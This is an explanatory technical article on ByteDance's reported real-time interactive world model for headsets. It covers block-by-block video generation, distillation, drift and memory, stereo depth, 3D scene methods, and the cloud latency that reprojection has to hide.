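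The loan means ByteDance can afford an expensive world model, but nobody has reported how much of the money, if any, will go to one. ByteDance is also training large language models and running Doubao for more than 200 million people a day. Computing power may be scarcer than money for a world model. According to 钛媒体, LatePost reported that even ByteDance no longer had enough computing power to support many lines of research at once. Zhang's reported decision to direct some of that power to this project may therefore matter more than the loan.

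### Why would the founder get involved?

In his 2021 letter, Zhang named virtual reality alongside the life sciences and scientific computing, but he didn't describe worlds that AI generates. 字母榜 reads a lot into those two words when it treats the letter as an early announcement of the world model. Zhang's trip to negotiate for Pico is better evidence of a real interest, because he gave it his own time. That interest may explain why he wants the model to work with a headset, but not why he stepped in five years later.

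ByteDance's strength in video is a better reason. According to Bloomberg's sources, as translated by 凤凰网科技, Zhang wants to use that strength to enter the field of world models. This fits his July remarks about Seedance and his November complaint about data. If ByteDance has too little text to catch up quickly in language models, a field that depends on video looks more promising.

Rivals have some of this strength too. Google owns YouTube and has its own video generator, Veo. People who work with Seed's data told 36Kr that Seedance could gain little more from pretraining and needed cleaner data. The investor Guo Tao told Li that ByteDance was short of data on physical interaction, which ordinary short videos don't supply. Skill in video also doesn't explain why the project needs Zhang, since Seed could have pursued it under Wu.

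字母榜 suggested slow progress as a possible reason for Zhang's involvement, citing Wu's complaints. The timing fits, since 36Kr reported the disappointing results in June and Bloomberg reported Zhang's involvement in September. However, none of Bloomberg's sources gave this as his motive, and he may have been involved before anyone reported it.

The tasks those sources described point to a more practical reason for Zhang's involvement. Wu runs Seed, but the planned product also needs Volcano Engine's data centres, Pico's headset and Douyin's audience. Someone has to settle disputes between these businesses and decide which other projects give up computing power. Liang has the authority to do this as chief executive, but Zhang is an obvious choice because he founded the company and already spends much of his time on AI.

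## How can a video generator respond to its user in real time?

ByteDance has not published the reported model's architecture. The closest evidence is the company's reports on Seedance, which Bloomberg's sources say the model builds on, and papers in which ByteDance researchers and interns made ordinary video generators interactive. The generators in those papers produce video in short blocks, finish each block very quickly, and read the user's latest input before starting the next.

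### How Seedance generates a clip

One second of 720p video at 24 frames per second has about 22 million pixels, too many for a large model to work on directly. Seedance therefore works on compressed video. According to *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the first version included a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses video into a much smaller grid of numbers and later turns the grid back into pixels.

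A second network, the diffusion transformer, generates the video. It starts with a grid of random noise and removes the noise over many steps until a clear video remains. At every step it relates all parts of the clip to one another, which helps keep a baker's apron the same throughout the video.

Later versions added sound. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a transformer with separate branches for picture and sound, and a module that connects them so that voices match lip movements. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a single architecture that generates both together and accepts text, images, audio and video as input. It produces clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p. At the launch of Seedance 2.5, ByteDance Seed wrote that it builds on the same architecture and doubles the maximum length to 30 seconds. The company has described 2.0 and 2.5 only in general terms, but they probably still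 use a diffusion transformer, like their predecessors.

With this design, a viewer can't change the video while it is being generated. All the frames become clear together, so halfway through, the model has a blurry version of the entire walk through the old town, including the left turn at the bakery, but no finished street from which to turn right instead. Changing the end of the clip would also affect the beginning, because each part depends on all the others. *Vidu S2* (2026), a paper on real-time video, puts the usual wait for a clip at minutes or even tens of minutes.

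### Generating one block at a time

An interactive model finishes one short block of video before it starts the next. It still uses diffusion inside each block, but the blocks follow one another in order, as *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) explains. With the user's actions included, the model learns this probability distribution:

p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, a₁, …, aₖ)

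- xₖ is the next block of video, which may be a single frame or a second or more.
- x₁ to xₖ₋₁ are the blocks that the model has already generated.
- a₁ to aₖ are the user's actions so far, such as key presses, camera moves or spoken instructions. The last of them, aₖ, arrives just before the new block.
- The vertical bar means "given", and p is the probability of each possible next block.

The formula gives probabilities because many continuations are plausible. The street to the right of the bakery might lead to a church or a fountain. If the model generates the church, later blocks have to match it.

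The list of actions stops at aₖ because the user hasn't yet decided what to do next.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) created Seaweed APT2 by converting one of ByteDance's existing video models in this way, as they describe in *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*. In the original model, every frame could influence every other frame. They changed the connections so that later frames no longer influenced earlier ones, then trained the model to predict the next frame from real video.

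The system's autoencoder compresses four frames of video into one. Each block is one compressed frame, or a sixth of a second of video. The model stores its intermediate results for earlier frames in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process those frames again for every new block. To stop the cache from growing forever, the researchers kept only the last five seconds and the first frame.

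The model receives the user's commands with each block. For a walk through a scene, APT2 receives the position and direction of the virtual camera. In *ActWorld*, a later paper from ByteDance and Washington University in St. Louis, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2026) gave their model the same command both as camera geometry and as a short sentence, such as one describing the person moving forward while the camera turns right.

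Shorter blocks allow quicker responses. ActWorld's blocks have 33 frames, which is about 1.4 seconds of video. If the viewer presses a key while the model is working on a block, the key press takes effect only in the next one. This delay may be acceptable for picking up a plate, but a headset wearer who turns their head would notice it at once.

### Fewer steps for each block

Short blocks don't help if each takes minutes to generate. Ordinary diffusion models need dozens of steps, and *Helios* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reported that Wan 2.1, an open model with 14 billion parameters, could take about 50 minutes to generate a five-second video on one Nvidia A100 chip.

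The main remedy is distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slow one. Yuan and colleagues started from a common form of distillation, in which the fast model generates a video in a few steps and the researchers add noise to the result. Two other networks then estimate how to remove that noise. One represents the slow model, while the other keeps learning from the fast model's own videos. The difference between their estimates shows how the fast model's videos deviate from the slow model's, and training reduces that difference.

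Adversarial training doesn't need a slow model to copy. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated video from real video, and the generator learns to produce video that the discriminator can't tell apart from the real thing. Lin and colleagues used distillation as preparation and adversarial training for the final stage. The resulting model needs only one step per block.

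ByteDance had already reached this speed for complete clips. *Seaweed-7B* (2025) credits an earlier system, Seaweed-APT, with the first real-time generation of 720p video at 24 frames per second. But that system, which ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips, made clips of about two seconds all at once and was not interactive.

Helios combines both kinds of training and needs three steps instead of 50. It also does the early steps at low resolution, since they mainly determine the layout and colours. The slow version of Helios generated 0.54 frames per second, and working at several resolutions roughly doubled that. After distillation, it generated 19.53 frames per second, about 36 times the original speed.

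The loss of quality was small in the researchers' own tests. On short clips, the overall score fell from 6.35 to 6.00 out of 10. Yuan and colleagues consider these automatic scores only weakly related to what people prefer, so they also asked viewers to compare videos side by side. Across 200 responses, viewers favoured Helios over other fast models.

### How fast are the published systems?

| | Seaweed APT2 | Helios | ActWorld |
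|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lin and colleagues, June 2025 | Yuan and colleagues, March 2026 | Xiong and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion | 14 billion |
| Steps per block | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Resolution and hardware | 736 × 416 on one H100; 1280 × 720 on eight | 640 × 384 on one H100 | 640 × 384; hardware for live use not given |
| Frames per second | 24.8 on one chip; 24.2 on eight | 19.5 | Described as real-time; no figure |
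| Length in main tests | Up to 1,440 frames (one minute) | Up to 1,440 frames | 330 frames |
| User's control | Camera, or a person's pose in a separate model | New text prompts during the video | Keyboard, mouse and 40 kinds of action |

Only APT2 came from Seed. Helios started from Wan 2.1, and its lead researcher was at Peking University and did the work during an internship at ByteDance. ActWorld started from Helios, and its ByteDance researchers are in the company's Intelligent Creation division. The papers are therefore evidence of what people at ByteDance know how to do, but not of which method the reported model uses.

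ActWorld comes closest to what ByteDance demonstrated in October. Its users move with a keyboard and mouse and can also open, pour, cut or pick up objects, whereas most earlier systems only let users walk and look around. ActWorld's list of actions doesn't include making a new object appear, as the spoon did on the Douyin programme.

Bloomberg reported a frame rate of 20 per second, which is ordinary for these papers, and a latency of 0.05 seconds, which is harder to match. Lin and colleagues gave a latency of 0.16 seconds for APT2 on one chip, which is the time it needs to generate a block of four frames. If a key press arrives just after a block has started, the model has to finish that block and then generate the next one, so the user can wait up to 0.32 seconds to see the effect.

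If Bloomberg's figure is only the time per image, the model could still take longer to respond to a key press. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model that runs a game at 20 frames per second, which allows 50 milliseconds per frame. The model takes about 70 milliseconds to make each pair of frames, or 35 per frame, so it is fast enough to keep up with the game, but a key press still needs at least 70 milliseconds to take effect.

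Size is another obstacle to applying these results to Seedance. If Seedance 2.0 has the 200 billion parameters that Zeng Yan argued for, it is about 14 times as large as Helios. ByteDance would need to train a much smaller version for live use or spread the work over many chips. Seedance also generates sound, which APT2 and Helios do not, so a full conversion would have to keep sound and picture synchronized from block to block.

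### Drift

When a model generates each block of video from its own earlier output, small errors can build up. Researchers call this drift, and whole-clip models largely avoid it. If one block makes the bakery's wall slightly too yellow, the next block starts from that wall and may make it a little yellower. After a minute, the whole street may look orange.

Lin and colleagues saw strong drift after 20 to 30 seconds in the three systems they compared with APT2, including their own slower diffusion model. Yuan and colleagues distinguished several forms of drift. Colours can shift, and the picture can become blurred or noisy. The video can also jump back to an earlier scene, because the model numbers its frames and was not trained on numbers as high as those in a long video.

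Generated video can deteriorate partly because a model normally learns to continue real video, but in use has to continue its own output, including its mistakes. When Lin and colleagues trained APT2 only on real past frames in the adversarial stage, the picture deteriorated badly within a few frames of use. They therefore had the model generate long videos during training, continuing from its own output.

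Real one-minute shots are rare, and the average shot in most training collections lasts eight seconds. The researchers therefore cut the generated minute into pieces of about ten seconds, which the discriminator compared with real video of that length. In one-minute tests, training on 60 seconds instead of 10 raised the score for motion and consistency over time from 85.86 to 89.79, and the score for the quality of individual frames from 57.92 to 62.16. Training on 20 seconds gave a higher frame-quality score of 65.69.

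Yuan and colleagues chose a method that takes less computation. They trained Helios on real video but damaged the past frames by changing their brightness, adding noise or blurring them, so the model learned to continue properly from flawed frames. They also always kept the first frame as a colour reference, and numbered frames relative to the current block so that the numbers didn't grow as the video got longer.

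| Version of Helios before distillation | Score for long videos (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.47 |
| Without the first frame as a reference | 5.51 |
| Without damaged frames in training | 4.70 |

The two groups disagree about whether a model has to be trained on its own output. Lin and colleagues considered this critical and argued that adding noise to real frames doesn't remove the underlying mismatch. Yuan and colleagues tried it with the distilled Helios, and the score fell slightly, from 6.34 to 6.11. Both groups may be right about their own systems, since APT2 makes each block in a single step and has no later step to correct an error. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* proposes a compromise, which is to simulate the model's typical errors and train on those.

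The first frame may be a less useful reference for an interactive world than these tests suggest. It works well when the scene stays much the same for a minute. In the October demonstration, the user went from a room to outer space, and a model that kept comparing its colours with those of the first frame might have made space look too much like the room.

### Forgetting

A generated world can keep the same colours while its buildings change. If the viewer walks away from a bakery and the model no longer has any record of it, the model will generate something plausible when the viewer looks back, perhaps a bank, or a bakery with a different door.

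APT2 is prone to this because its cache covers only five seconds. Some older information survives indirectly in the later frames, but Lin and colleagues listed as a limitation that the model has difficulty keeping the subject and scene consistent. Training doesn't correct this, because the discriminator evaluates short pieces separately. If a street has a bakery in one piece and a bank in its place in the next, both pieces can pass as real. When the researchers ran the model for five minutes, it kept producing video, but with visible faults.

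The camera tests show a similar weakness. APT2 scored lower than CameraCtrl II, an earlier system, for keeping the scene's shape consistent, at 81 against 89. But it followed the requested camera position more accurately, with an error of 0.12 against 0.15.

Keeping everything in memory would avoid this, but the model would gradually slow down because it would have more to search for every new block. Helios instead stores recent frames in detail and older ones more coarsely, which reduces the data about eightfold. Its memory still holds only the first frame and 20 compressed frames, which cover a little over three seconds of video at 24 frames per second.

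Xiong and colleagues found a problem with sorting memories by age. If a user fills a bottle and then walks around the room, the frames that show the filling soon become coarse or disappear, even though they determine what the bottle should look like later. ActWorld therefore prioritizes frames in which someone touches or moves an object. It also keeps a separate store of 16 entries that record what happened and what the objects looked like.

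These changes helped, but less than ActWorld's lead over rival systems suggests. An AI model judged that ActWorld fully carried out 57.8% of the actions, against 20.1% for the best of six rivals. Without the new memory, ActWorld still reached 52.9%. Most of its lead must have come from elsewhere, probably from 100,000 training videos of people and other subjects performing such actions and from a separate description for each block. The researchers also designed the test themselves and used the same 40 verbs as in training.

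Movement was much less reliable. ActWorld matched both the keyboard and the mouse command in only 20.6% of blocks, according to software that reconstructed the camera's path, though this was slightly better than the best rival. Some of the errors may come from the software, and viewers gave ActWorld 3.69 out of 5 for following the controls, but users expect the controls to work nearly every time.

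Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried another kind of memory in *Wonder*, a paper from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University. Their model keeps all earlier frames in full detail but uses only a few of them for each block. It picks these by comparing short summaries, so it can retrieve a view of the bakery from a minute ago when the camera turns back. Because the number of frames it uses stays the same, the model still runs at 16 frames per second as the video gets longer.

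*Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) lists four things that remain difficult to achieve together: recalling a place from a different angle, keeping moving characters recognisable, changing the world on request, and doing all this in real time. ByteDance's reported model would need all four for the uses Bloomberg described.

### What SeedRealtime could add to voice control

Bloomberg wrote that users would control the world by voice or movement. A head turn can go directly to the model as a change in camera position. Speech first has to be converted into an instruction the model can use, and the system also has to distinguish instructions from anything else the user says.

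Existing systems show that the later part of this process works. Zhang and colleagues reported that the voice-steered characters of Vidu S1 run at 540p and up to 42 frames per second on consumer graphics chips. *Video = World + Event Stream* (2026) describes Wan-Streamer v0.3, which turns the user's speech into words and actions for a character and then generates matching sound and pictures. In Helios, a user can change the text prompt while the video is running. The model moves from the old prompt to the new one over several steps, because an abrupt change can cause flicker or a sudden jump in the scene.

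ByteDance's SeedRealtime, which can watch, listen and speak at the same time, could handle the earlier part. ByteDance Seed announced it on August 5 in *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026), and it became available to all users of the Doubao app the same day, according to TMTPost's *字节跳动发布音视频全双工大模型SeedRealtime*. The model answers in speech and, as far as ByteDance has said, doesn't generate video.

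Older voice assistants often pass speech through separate programs for recognition, understanding and reply, which adds delay and loses information. SeedRealtime does all three in one model. It also decides continuously whether to respond, instead of waiting for a separate program to detect that the user has finished. In ByteDance's own tests with human evaluators, this halved timing problems, such as interrupting the user or reacting to background noise.

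In a virtual world, SeedRealtime could tell a command such as "open the door" from a remark to someone else in the room. In one of ByteDance's examples, set in a noisy airport, it ignored a comment between two companions about a flight but answered when the user asked it about the flight. The model also uses gestures, gaze and the current scene to interpret words like "that", so if it received the generated video as well as the user's voice, it could tell which of three doors the user wanted to open.

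SeedRealtime could then send the world model a short instruction with the next block. This would be a natural extension, since SeedRealtime can already use other software tools during a conversation, but ByteDance has announced no connection between the two. ByteDance has also given no response time for SeedRealtime and lists a shorter delay among its goals. A delay matters less for voice control than for head movements, because saying "open the door" already takes about a second, and the speaker may not mind waiting a moment for the door to move.

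## What makes generated video spatial?

The interactive systems in the papers above generate one flat picture at a time, which is enough for a phone or a monitor. A headset needs two matching pictures, one for each eye, as well as objects of the right size and a view that follows the wearer's head. A system described as "spatial video" may provide all three or only the matching pictures.

### What a headset needs

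The brain reads depth from small sideways shifts between the two eyes' pictures. Any other difference, such as mismatched letters on a bakery sign or one picture sitting slightly higher, may make the viewer see a shimmer or get tired eyes.

Size matters more in a headset than on a phone. A house can be four centimetres tall on a phone screen and still look like a house, but in a headset the same house can look like a toy if the shifts between the left-eye and right-eye images are wrong.

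The picture also has to shift as the head moves. When the wearer turns right, the street must slide left across the displays so that it seems to stay still. According to 智东西, the Space Pro refreshes its displays 90 times per second, or four and a half times for every image from a model running at 20 frames per second. With a finished 180-degree video, the headset can shift the picture without help, because it already has the whole picture and only has to select another part of it.

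ifanr described a further problem that better video can't solve. The eyes turn inward to look at a virtual object that seems near, but they still have to focus at the fixed distance set by the headset's optics, and this conflict can make people dizzy. ifanr credited the Space Pro with a lens that removes the conflict. But Pico's launch text, carried by 雷峰网, places that lens in the cameras that film the wearer's real surroundings, so it probably doesn't help with generated video.

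### Calculating depth from two pictures

For two cameras side by side, pointing the same way, the geometry is simple:

depth = focal length × eye distance / pixel shift

Depth is the distance to an object. The focal length, in pixels, measures how much the camera magnifies. The pixel shift is how far apart the object's horizontal positions are in the two pictures.

Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an eye distance of 6 centimetres. If the bakery door shifts by 30 pixels, it is 1,000 × 0.06 / 30 = 2 metres away. An error of a single pixel has very different effects at different distances:

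| True distance | Correct shift | Apparent distance, shift 1 pixel too large | Apparent distance, shift 1 pixel too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 30 pixels | 1.94 m | 2.07 m |
| 10 m | 6 pixels | 8.6 m | 12 m |
| 30 m | 2 pixels | 20 m | 60 m |

An error of one pixel moves the door by a few centimetres, but it could put a church 30 metres away at twice its distance. The viewer may not notice the church's shift, because the brain also judges distance from familiar sizes and from which objects block others. An error that changes from one image to the next is easier to see, because it makes a solid wall seem to waver. Sharper pictures reduce the effect of a one-pixel error. At the Space Pro's average of 40 pixels per degree, the focal length is about 2,300 pixels, so the resulting error in distance is less than half as large.

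The formula also explains the toy house. Suppose a model generates the two views as if the eyes were 12 centimetres apart. Every shift doubles, but the viewer's brain still expects 6 centimetres, so the door appears to be 1 metre away and half its real size. Bringing the viewpoints closer together makes the world look bigger. ByteDance's October demonstration showed a room through the eyes of a miniature person. In a headset, that room would need viewpoints 3 millimetres apart if the person were a twentieth of normal size.

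### Turning the head and leaning sideways

A head can turn left and right, nod, and tilt towards a shoulder. A system that responds to these three rotations has three degrees of freedom. A system with six also responds when the head moves sideways, up and down, or forwards and back.

Turning the head is easy to support because the eyes stay in almost the same place, so one wide picture for each eye can show everything the viewer might turn towards.

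When the viewer leans, the same formula applies, with the length of the lean replacing the eye distance. A lean of 30 centimetres to the left shifts the bakery door 2 metres away by 150 pixels, but a church 50 metres away by only 6. An alley hidden behind a lamp post may come into view. A video made for one position doesn't show that alley, so another part of the system has to supply it.

If the video doesn't adjust when the viewer's head moves, the whole scene moves with the head. Many people find this uncomfortable, especially when objects in the scene are close.

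### Four ways to produce the views

| Method | Can the viewer lean? | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Generate both eyes' views together | No | Details that differ between the eyes; wrong scale |
| Estimate depth, shift pixels and fill the gaps | Slightly | Smeared or torn edges; bulging surfaces |
| Build a 3D scene | Yes, where the scene is complete | Holes and blur; objects that can't react |
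| Generate each new view from the user's movement | Yes | Delay, drift and forgetting |

#### Generating both views together

A model that generates the left-eye and right-eye pictures together can compare them as it works. It can also handle reflections, which appear at a different depth from the glass. This is difficult because the model must generate the same details in both pictures, shifted by exactly the right amount, in every frame. Ordinary videos provide little training for this because they show only one viewpoint.

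Seedance Space may work this way, since its videos have a separate picture for each eye. But it could also generate the left view and derive the right one from it. ByteDance has not said which it does.

The 180-degree format lets the viewer turn, but it doesn't mean that the viewer can lean or that the model has built a 3D scene. The headset displays 105 degrees at once, so the viewer can turn about 37 degrees to either side before the edge of the video appears.

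Depth may also weaken before that edge. Most 180-degree video uses two fixed viewpoints, side by side and facing forwards. For an object 60 degrees to one side, those viewpoints are effectively half as far apart, and at 90 degrees one is directly behind the other. Tilting the head causes a different error, because one eye is then higher than the other but the two images are still offset sideways. ByteDance could correct some of this, perhaps by estimating depth in the headset, but it hasn't described any such correction.

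#### Shifting pixels

The second method starts with an ordinary flat picture. Software estimates the distance of every pixel, calculates how far each should shift, and moves them to create a new view. In the example above, a person 2 metres away shifts by 30 pixels and a wall 6 metres away by 10. This leaves a strip 20 pixels wide beside the person where the original picture has no information, so the software has to make up that part of the wall. If the viewer leans 30 centimetres, the strip would be 100 pixels wide, so the method suits small movements.

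ByteDance has published a tool for the first step. *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Seed that takes any number of images and estimates the depth of each pixel and the position of each camera. For every pixel, the model predicts a ray, meaning a starting point and a direction, and a distance along it. Together these give a point in 3D space, and points from different images combine into one scene.

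Real depth measurements are often noisy or full of gaps, which makes them poor training data. So the researchers trained a "teacher" model on computer-generated scenes, where every distance is known, and used it to label real images. They aligned its labels with the real measurements to keep the distances right.

On the researchers' own benchmark, Depth Anything 3 located cameras 35.7% more accurately on average than VGGT, the best earlier system. It also reconstructed shapes more accurately, by 23.6% according to the paper's abstract and 25.1% according to its main text.

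A version that estimates distances in metres had average errors of 7% to 13% across five test collections, or 14 to 26 centimetres for the bakery door. Uneven errors are worse than a uniform one because they bend flat walls, while a uniform error only makes the scene look a little too large or small. Training with the teacher's labels slightly increased some of these average errors but gave objects sharper outlines. That may be a good trade for shifting pixels, because a blurred outline leaves part of a person's shoulder stuck to the wall behind.

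ByteDance already uses this general method in products. According to Pico's launch text, the Space Pro can turn flat films into 3D during playback without sending them to the cloud. Rubloff reported in *ByteDance MultiMedia Lab Builds a 4D Media System* that the company's MultiMedia Lab has a similar system for images, recordings and live streams. On a phone, the viewer tilts the screen to see slightly around objects.

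#### Building a 3D scene

A 3D scene stores the bakery as an object with a shape and a position. A mesh represents its surface as many small triangles, which the computer covers with colours and materials. Gaussian splatting instead uses many small translucent blobs, each with a position, size, colour and opacity. The computer projects the blobs onto the screen and blends them. Meshes suit solid objects that users will pick up or open, while splats often work better for hair and other fine detail.

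*Seed3D 2.0* (2026) describes the second version of Seed3D, ByteDance's mesh generator. One network turns an image into a rough shape, and a second adds sharp edges and fine detail. Another model then produces the colours and maps of where the surface is metallic or rough. This model has to estimate how much of the image's appearance comes from the lighting, and the paper lists common mistakes in such systems, including treating a bright highlight as metal.

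The system can also build whole rooms. A language model uses a text prompt to plan where the objects go, and Seed3D 2.0 generates each object separately. One example prompt is for a living room of 6.8 by 4.2 metres with a film corner, a music corner and a toy car on the carpet. Other modules split furniture into parts and work out how the parts move. For example, a video model generates a clip of a drawer opening, and the system measures the movement to find out how far the drawer opens.

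ByteDance asked 60 raters with experience in 3D modelling to compare single objects from Seed3D 2.0 with those from five commercial systems. For complete objects with materials, the raters preferred Seed3D 2.0 to Tencent's Hunyuan3D-3.1 in 69.0% of comparisons and to Rodin Gen2 in 89.9%. On shape alone, they preferred it to Hunyuan3D-3.1 in only 55.2%. The study didn't test rooms, and *Seed3D 2.0* lists larger and more varied scenes as future work.

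Splats usually start from photographs or video. With an added component, Depth Anything 3 can predict them directly from 12 images of a place. It beat every system the researchers compared it with, but the squared error in its new views was a little over twice as high on two collections unlike its training data. The researchers suspected that the unfamiliar camera positions mattered more than the content of the scenes.

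The MultiMedia Lab makes volumetric video, like the walk-in concerts Pico presented in December. Its best recordings need 10 to 100 cameras and processing after the event, and they stream at less than 30 megabits per second. For live use, the lab's LiveGS system needs only a few synchronised cameras or several iPhones. It uses small blobs for faces and hands and larger ones for plain areas, which reduces the number of blobs by about 70%. According to the lab, LiveGS rebuilds more than 30 frames per second on one Nvidia A10 chip and streams them at 10 to 20 megabits per second.

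Motion causes additional errors. If a singer takes off a coat, for example, what looked like one surface becomes two, and blobs that followed the singer's body may stretch between them. Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community's *How AI is Revolutionizing 3D Content Creation for Immersive Experiences* summarised the lab's remedy, which combines lasting blobs with others that exist only briefly.

#### Generating each view from movement

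An interactive video model can treat a viewer's lean as another camera movement. It generates the alley behind the lamp post when the viewer leans far enough to see it, so no one has to model the alley beforehand. This approach is the closest to what Bloomberg described, and it has the weaknesses of block-by-block generation. 李 reported that Google's Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only about a minute, and that its controls lagged.

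A single video stream of this kind is still flat. For a headset to show depth, the model would have to generate a matching view of every frame for the other eye, or the system would have to derive one by shifting pixels.

### Memory and freedom to change

A 3D scene keeps a place consistent because its data remains stored. If the viewer leaves a bakery and returns an hour later, the computer draws the same triangles or blobs again, whereas an interactive video model may not reproduce the bakery as it was.

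Once a 3D scene exists, displaying it also takes little computation. The same objects are drawn again from the second eye's position, so the two views match automatically. Rubloff reported that an iPhone 15 could display LiveGS scenes at about 30 frames per second. Seaweed APT2 needed an H100, a data-centre chip, to generate fewer frames per second at a low resolution. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to build the 3D scene, but a scene can be built once for a thousand viewers, while an interactive model has to generate separate video for each of them.

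Generated frames have an advantage over a 3D scene when the world changes. In a 3D scene, a drawer opens only if a person or program has given it a joint. If the user wants to flood a bakery, the system needs a way to simulate water and wet bread. A video model that has learned what floods look like can generate the next frames, although the water may not behave correctly.

ByteDance could combine the methods by having the reported model generate one picture for each frame, then using depth estimation to create the second eye's view and adjust for small head movements. The largest version of Depth Anything 3 processes 37.6 images per second on an Nvidia A100, faster than the 20 frames per second that Bloomberg's source gave. But Lin, Chen and colleagues measured that speed on sets of 32 images at only 504 × 336 pixels, and a live system would have to process each frame as it arrived.

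## Can the cloud deliver such a world fast enough, and at what cost?

A cloud service could probably keep up with a viewer who only turns their head, because the headset can correct most of the delay itself. It would have more trouble with leaning and with actions such as opening a door. Running a live world is also expensive, with the lowest published cost at one to two dollars per user-hour, and filling a headset's displays takes far more computation than producing a flat picture.

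### From head movement to picture

Suppose a viewer in the old town turns towards the bakery. *Evaluating Wi-Fi Performance for VR Streaming* (2026) describes how existing software streams virtual reality from a server to a headset, and a generated world would need much the same loop:

1. Sensors in the headset measure the new head position.
2. The headset uploads the position to the server.
3. The server produces a frame for that position. A game server draws it from 3D objects, while ByteDance's model would generate it.
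4. The server compresses the frame.
5. The frame travels back over the network.
6. The headset decodes it.
7. The display shows it at the next refresh.

Ordinary video services send several seconds of video in advance, so viewers don't notice a short network problem. A server can't send a live world in advance, because it needs the latest tracking data for every frame, as *Towards Reliable Cloud VR over Wi-Fi 7* (2026) explains. A delay to or from the server therefore affects what the viewer sees.

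### What could 0.05 seconds mean?

Bloomberg's article in The Star gives a latency of about 50 milliseconds at 20 frames per second, but no source says which of these steps the figure covers. The table compares two possibilities. Only the 50-millisecond figure comes from Bloomberg's source, and the other times are assumptions for a user with good Wi-Fi near a data centre.

| Step | If 50 ms covers only generation | If 50 ms covers the whole trip |
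|---|---|---|
| Measuring the head position | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Upload | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Generation | 50 ms | 12 ms |
| Compression | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Download | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Decoding | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Waiting for the display | 6 ms | 6 ms |
| Total | 88 ms | 50 ms |

If 50 milliseconds covered the whole trip, the model would have about 12 milliseconds to generate a frame. It could then produce about 80 frames per second, so it would be odd for ByteDance to stop at 20, unless it used the remaining time to serve other people on the same chips. The 50 milliseconds more likely covers generation alone, since that is the time available for each frame at 20 frames per second. Researchers often measure latency this way. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026), for example, counts only computation and leaves out image encoding, the network and delivery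 to the user.

Even 88 milliseconds is optimistic, because the model would have to start a new frame just as the head position arrives. If it has just started a frame, the viewer waits up to 50 milliseconds longer.

Generating frames in blocks, as Seaweed APT2 does, adds more delay. Li and Chen (2026), in *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity*, timed the world model Matrix-Game 2.0 on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics chip. The model took 376 milliseconds to generate each block of 12 frames. That is a smooth 32 frames per second, but the user's commands can affect the video only about once every 0.4 seconds.

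*Swerve, Don't Wait* (2026) examines a way to respond sooner by letting a key press change a block the model is still generating. The change may need extra computing steps, and the picture freezes while the model runs them. If a block plays for 0.4 seconds and normally takes four steps, each extra step freezes the picture for 0.1 seconds.

### How the headset hides the delay

A viewer's head turning at 100 degrees per second moves 5 degrees in 50 milliseconds. At the Space Pro's average of 40 pixels per degree, the bakery would then be 200 pixels out of place. At the centre, where PICO reports 45 pixels per degree, the error would be 225 pixels.

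Headsets hide most of this error with reprojection, also called timewarp. Just before each refresh of the display, which comes every 11.1 milliseconds on the Space Pro, the headset measures the head position again and shifts the last frame to match. If the viewer has turned 5 degrees to the right since the server received their position, the headset moves the picture 5 degrees to the left.

This works well for turning, because a turn changes the direction of the bakery and the distant church by the same angle. The headset doesn't need to know how far away they are, and the calculation takes little computing power, as Antonov explained in *Asynchronous Timewarp Examined*, an article for Oculus Rift developers. The calculation also doesn't involve the cloud. The Space Pro's end-to-end latency is 10 milliseconds, according to IT168's *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，构建虚实融合的智能空间体验* (2026). The head moves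 only 1 degree in that time, and the headset can predict part of that movement.

The server has to send a picture wider than the display, or a black strip appears at the edge when the headset shifts the picture to match a head turn. *Traffic Characteristics of Extended Reality* (2023) gives the example of a 120-degree view that needs a 132-degree picture. This leaves 6 degrees to spare on each side, which a head turning at 100 degrees per second uses up in 60 milliseconds.

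A generated frame could need a much larger margin. If it is 88 milliseconds old when it appears and stays on the display for another 50, the head may have turned almost 14 degrees before the next frame replaces it. The Space Pro's 105-degree view would then need a picture about 133 degrees wide. Predicting the head's movement reduces this margin, but it fails when the viewer suddenly changes direction.

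#### Leaning

If the viewer leans sideways at 30 centimetres per second, the head moves 1.5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. On the Space Pro, a cup half a metre away should then shift by about 69 pixels, the bakery door 2 metres away by about 17, and a church 50 metres away by less than one pixel. Shifting the whole picture by one amount cannot match all three. Antonov wrote that without a correction for distance, sideways movement close to detailed objects can make the world look unstable and cause discomfort.

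Meta's *App Spacewarp* describes a better correction for its Quest headsets. A game draws 36 frames per second, and the headset creates another 36. With each frame, the game also supplies how far away objects are and how they are moving, so the headset can shift different parts of the picture by different amounts. A game has this information because its software placed every object, but a video model produces only pixels. ByteDance would have to estimate distance and movement, and the wall hidden behind the cup would still be missing.

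The Space Pro would also have to fill in more images than a Quest. Meta's system creates one image for every real one, while going from 20 frames to 90 refreshes per second requires an average of three and a half. *Masking Judder in Foveated Rendering with Phase-Shifted Noise* (2026) notes that visible errors increase with the number of frames a headset fills in using motion data.

#### Actions and moving objects

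Reprojection can't speed up the world's response to an action. If the viewer pushes the bakery door, the last frame still shows it closed, and shifting that frame won't show it open. The viewer has to wait for the full round trip to the data centre. Meta similarly warns that in its own system, head movements feel nearly as fast as in a game running at the full frame rate, but the response to handheld controllers may be slower.

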